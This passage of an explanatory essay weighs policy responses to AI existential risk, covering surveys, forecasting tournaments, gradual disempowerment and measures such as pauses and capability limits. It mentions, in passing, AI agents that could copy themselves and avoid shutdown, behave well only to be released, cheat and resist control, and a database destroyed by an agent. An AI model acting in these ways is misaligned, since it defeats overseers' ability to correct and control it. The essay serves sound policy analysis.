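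Suppose the government could instead spend the same money on present dangers and save 400,000 people for certain. The measure against catastrophe is then the better choice only if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.5 per cent. If the probability is 0.1 per cent, the measure saves on average 320,000 fewer people than spending on present dangers would. If it is 10 per cent, the measure saves on average 7.6 million more.

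The size of the loss is also open to argument. An AI takeover might leave most people alive, and it is hard to say how many deaths would be as bad as a permanent loss of freedom. Some people would count the loss as far larger, because extinction would also prevent all future lives. If there would otherwise be 10,000 trillion future lives, the measure would be better than the present-day spending even if the chance of catastrophe were one in 100 million. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God. Counting only people now alive avoids that problem but makes the probability matter much more.

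### What AI researchers say

The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Katja Grace and her colleagues published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked one group how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. If the loss is counted as eight billion lives, the measure in the example would save an expected 4 million lives using the median and 13 million using the mean, so either figure would justify it.

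The answers are hard to reconcile, however. When Grace and her colleagues asked another group about the same outcome but named people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median rose to 10 per cent. A catastrophe with one particular cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause, so at least one group's answer must be wrong. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the same thing had happened in their 2022 survey. Naming a cause may have raised the estimates by making the catastrophe easier to imagine.

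Only 15 per cent of the researchers contacted for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* took part, and those who did may have been unusually worried or unusually relaxed. The paper also mentions a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of other rare events as examples.

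More recent surveys show how much the estimate depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject nearly the same question. Their median answer before the event was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it.

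Asking AI systems to estimate the risk doesn't help. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the same question the researchers had answered. The models' median answer was 10 per cent, and nine in ten gave between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, while nine in ten of the human researchers gave between 0 and 70 per cent. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had published. An official who consulted several chatbots could easily mistake their similar answers for agreement among experts.

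### Forecasters who would not converge

Surveys collect quick answers, but the Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters and specialists debate threats to humanity for four months, in the same 2022 tournament that asked about the mathematical Olympiad. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. The break-even point in the example was 0.5 per cent, so the two groups would have given the government opposite advice.

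In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They read, wrote and talked over eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent.

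The two groups understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well. They also looked for questions whose answers, known before 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

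Most of the disagreement came from broader beliefs about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The two groups also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, such as a collapse in population or well-being, their estimates were much closer, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

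Events since then count a little against the sceptics. Superforecasters predicted AI's results at the mathematical Olympiad less accurately than specialists did, and people who underestimated AI's progress may also have underestimated its dangers. But one of the sceptics' main reasons for doubt was the difficulty of killing people in remote places, and a gold medal in mathematics is no evidence of how hard that would be.

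A low estimate didn't necessarily make people complacent. One sceptic thought that a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25 per cent chance. That is correct in the example, because both figures are above the break-even point. Governments need a precise probability only for expensive measures.

### Are the numbers worth using?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing like human extinction from AI has ever happened. Astronomers can use physics and records of small impacts to calculate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves personal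 judgement, and they call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's good record is little reason to trust her estimates of very rare events. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is just as good except that she never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet under a standard scoring rule it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to establish that she was the worse forecaster.

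Some skeptics suspect that published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. They also object on principle to restricting people's freedom on the basis of a guess. They think a government that stops a company from releasing a model should be able to give reasons that the company could not reasonably reject.

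But a government can't avoid using a probability by refusing to state one. In the example, rejecting the measure means acting as though the chance of catastrophe is below 0.5 per cent. The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people already rely on implicit forecasts when they debate these policies, and that he wanted to make those forecasts visible. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restricting AI development would increase it.

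They answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to prove their case. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make the danger any smaller. It also applies much better to a ban on open models than to spending on security research, which restricts nobody. Their criticism of the numbers is a convincing reason not to base a policy on the difference between 3 and 6 per cent, but it gives no reason to think the true figure is close to zero.

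Another reader of the essay noticed that even a very accurate forecast can be misread, because it usually allows for what people will do to prevent the disaster. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for the Earth and were sure that engineers would deflect it, they would put the chance of extinction near zero, but the engineers would still have to deflect it. Estimates of AI risk have the same ambiguity, and Christiano's changed greatly depending on whether he assumed that development would slow down.

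Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests replacing the single number with two, a belief and a plausibility. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You have evidence for a star on only one side in six, which Lohn calls your belief, but there could be stars on as many as four, which he calls the plausibility. The gap between the two measures how little you know about the die. You might otherwise guess that the chance of rolling a star is one in three, the share of stars among the sides you have seen, and that single number would not show the gap.

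Two experts can therefore both say 25 per cent and mean very different things. One may think the evidence is complete and points to a one-in-four chance. By that estimate, the measure in the example saves 20 million people, and the expert should support it at once. The other may have almost no evidence, with belief at 0.1 per cent and plausibility at 99.7 per cent. The measure then saves anywhere from 80,000 to nearly 80 million people, so this expert should first try to find out more, if there is time. Lohn's method shows when research would be worth more than another survey, but it doesn't settle what a government should do when there is no time for research.

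### Does talk of takeover distract people?

Even if the risk of a takeover is real, discussing it could do harm by drawing attention away from problems AI is already causing. The journal *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial called "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and critics repeated it in September 2026.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues divided the complaint about talk of extinction into separate claims and looked for evidence of each. Critics say such talk attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet.

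Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of this. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. Executives also dominate policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries, where they usually play down the dangers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues called the distraction claim "largely unsupported", though they accepted there could be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from a company's training data would do little to prevent a takeover.

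A few laws can't show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the paper's authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI.

Experiments provide better evidence about what people think. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different kinds of risk.

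Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms, which they still considered more likely than a catastrophe. In the first experiment, it slightly raised their rating of AI's ability to cause immediate harm. Only one result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

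This is good evidence that people can worry about both dangers at once. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have a fixed number of pages and hours. The time a committee spends on superintelligence is unavailable for faulty benefit systems, even if its members care about both. To test for this, researchers would have to compare how committees and regulators spent their time before and after a wave of warnings, such as the one in September 2026.

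Campaigners might do better to talk about present harm in any case. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that warnings of extinction had not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more. The reaction to Coxon's resignation may have weakened their argument, but more time would be needed to know whether the interest lasted.

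### Authority that people can't take back

Trusting AI too much today could make it harder to control later. Suppose the benefits office whose chatbot invented rules had also dismissed its caseworkers. The manager might keep the chatbot even after discovering its mistakes, because no staff would be left to answer the letters.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something similar could happen to a whole society even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They point out that governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments and markets need them. A state funded by taxes on wages needs citizens who are healthy, educated and willing to work. If it were funded by taxes on AI companies' profits instead, it would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Workers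 would also lose the power to strike if AI could do their jobs.

People might see this coming and still find it hard to stop. A company that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to one that did not. Young people would avoid training for jobs they expected AI to take, so fewer people would be able to do those jobs if the AI failed. Voters could ask the government to step in, but the companies that gained most from AI would have more money to influence both the government and the voters. In the milder outcome, people would live well but have little say over the economy. In the worse one, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford necessities.

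Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI really will do most jobs better than people, so the problem they describe is different from overtrust. But both problems get worse when an institution loses the ability to work without AI, and practising without it would protect against both.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a more turbulent process (summarised in Jedlička, 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*). In her account, manipulation by AI assistants, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of people's rights each weaken society a little, until together they set off an irreversible collapse. If Kasirzadeh is right, work on present harms is also work on preventing a catastrophe, and people working on the two causes have much less reason to compete.

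Jedlička objects that both accounts include feedback that makes things worse but not feedback that makes them better. People organise, strike, vote and change the law in response to what they expect as well as what has already happened. The fines courts have imposed for invented citations are a small example.

This is a fair criticism of any claim that the decline would be smooth. It is less damaging to Kulveit and colleagues' main argument, because they consider resistance and give reasons it might fail. The disagreement is about whether people would resist while they still had the votes, money and skills to succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor also take slow social damage from AI very seriously, but in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they say it is unlikely to be existential.

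People could measure gradual disempowerment as it happened, unlike a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60 per cent of America's national income for over a century. A large and lasting fall in that share would be early evidence for their theory, especially if governments also came to depend less on taxes from ordinary people. If workers' share stayed near 60 per cent while AI spread through the economy, the theory would look much weaker.

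### Policies that serve both concerns

A measure that pays for itself by preventing present harm is worth taking even if the chance of a takeover is zero. Any protection against a takeover is then free. Other measures help against one danger but could make the other worse:

| Policy | If takeover is a real danger | If AI remains a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic evaluation | Reveals dangerous abilities and behaviour | Shows which products work |
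| Limits on agents' permissions | Give a misaligned agent less to use | Contain ordinary mistakes |
| Human sign-off on major actions | Lets people refuse | Catches errors before they do damage |
| Incident reporting | Gives early warning | Helps buyers and regulators learn from failures |
| Pauses | Give safety research time to catch up | Delay useful products |
| Capability limits | Keep AI within what people can control | Hold back useful systems |
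| Restrictions on open models | Keep powerful AI away from careless users | Concentrate power in a few companies |

The first four policies help in both cases, but only if institutions carry them out well. An evaluation has to measure reliability as well as capability, and should test what the system does when breaking a rule would help it succeed.

Limits on permissions would have saved Lemkin's database, but they are less dependable against models that can find unknown flaws in software. Developers should therefore test these limits regularly by attacking them with their own best models.

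Human sign-off can easily become a formality. If an employee has to review 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day, she has about 14 seconds for each. If the company asks her to review only the 20 that would be hardest to undo, such as deleting records or moving large sums, she has 24 minutes for each. She also needs to be able to say no without being punished for the delay.

Incident reporting might have helped before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report its agents' messages in May, outsiders could have asked whether it had closed the gap. Existing records are incomplete. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a public database of AI incidents relies on news stories, so it misses failures that journalists never hear about.

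Some critics argue that AI can cause a catastrophe only if people are careless, greedy or too trusting, so preventing human mistakes would make separate work on takeover unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people would have to study takeover scenarios to know which mistakes matter most. For example, an agent that behaves well so that it will be released would pass many checks that catch an unreliable one.

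### Policies that divide them

Researchers agree more about safety research than about the pace of progress. In Grace and her colleagues' survey, 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But when asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38 per cent chose a faster pace, 35 per cent a slower one and 27 per cent the current pace.

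Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise can settle this. Defending against a superintelligence would mean keeping powerful AI in a few hands, under close watch. They worry more about what people will do with AI, and they want to spread access and power widely. In their view, drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. A few companies would control something everyone needed, and only their own employees could study it properly. Many products would depend on the same model, so one flaw would expose them all, as when worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. As training became cheaper, governments would need increasingly harsh surveillance to enforce the rules.

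These are strong reasons against permanent licensing but weaker ones against a short pause, which would end before most of this could happen. They also have to be weighed against the fact that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to somebody trying to create a pandemic. Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power advanced AI would give anyone who had it, whether or not the AI ever disobeyed. Someone who finds takeover implausible could therefore still have good reasons to restrict the most dangerous open models.

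If a restriction might backfire, the chance of catastrophe must be much higher to justify it. Suppose the measure in the earlier example is a pause, with a 60 per cent chance of reducing the risk by 1 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of increasing it by the same amount, because less careful developers take the lead. The pause would then remove only 0.2 per cent of the risk on average. The chance of catastrophe would have to be above 2.5 per cent, five times the earlier break-even point, for the pause to be better than saving 400,000 people for certain. The specialists' median of 3 per cent would just justify it, and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent would not. People who agree about the probability of a takeover can therefore still disagree about a pause if they differ on how likely it is to backfire.

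By late 2026 some of the companies were proposing limits themselves. Amodei had called for companies and countries to coordinate the pace of development, and Christiano wanted to halt improvements in training algorithms until security was better. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

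Such an agreement needs a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity would be 10, and a better model would have a lower score. Measuring perplexity takes little compute and doesn't require anyone to agree on what counts as intelligence.

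Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to manipulate. He also warned that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A company that had reached the limit on predicting text could keep improving its agents that way. That would be unfortunate, because Christiano fears that this kind of training produces agents that cheat and resist control.

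The proposal has other weaknesses. An agreement among the leading companies would not bind anyone who stayed out, and the companies would have an interest in setting limits that suited them. But it is better designed than a fixed-length pause, because a company could continue as soon as its safeguards were good enough. If AI proved easy to control, the limits would delay development relatively little.

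Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to build resilience, so that society can cope with whatever AI does. They point out that even good forecasters of AI's abilities have been poor at predicting its social effects. Most observers did not foresee AI companions and their effects on mental health, and the expected wave of election manipulation had not arrived by September 2025. A government that prepares for only one disaster may therefore prepare for the wrong one.

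Nielsen accepts that fixing problems as they appear has worked for thousands of inventions, but doubts it will work if AI's abilities jump. He gives the example of William Leahy, a senior American admiral and explosives expert, who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

A middle course may be possible, because Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to be ready to change direction if AI develops unexpectedly. A government could set up the inspections, legal powers and international agreements that a pause would require, and use them only if there was evidence that AI had begun to build its successors with little human involvement. It would give up far less this way than by stopping now. The plan would work only if the government received that evidence in time, and companies currently decide how much of it outsiders see, as METR found at Anthropic.
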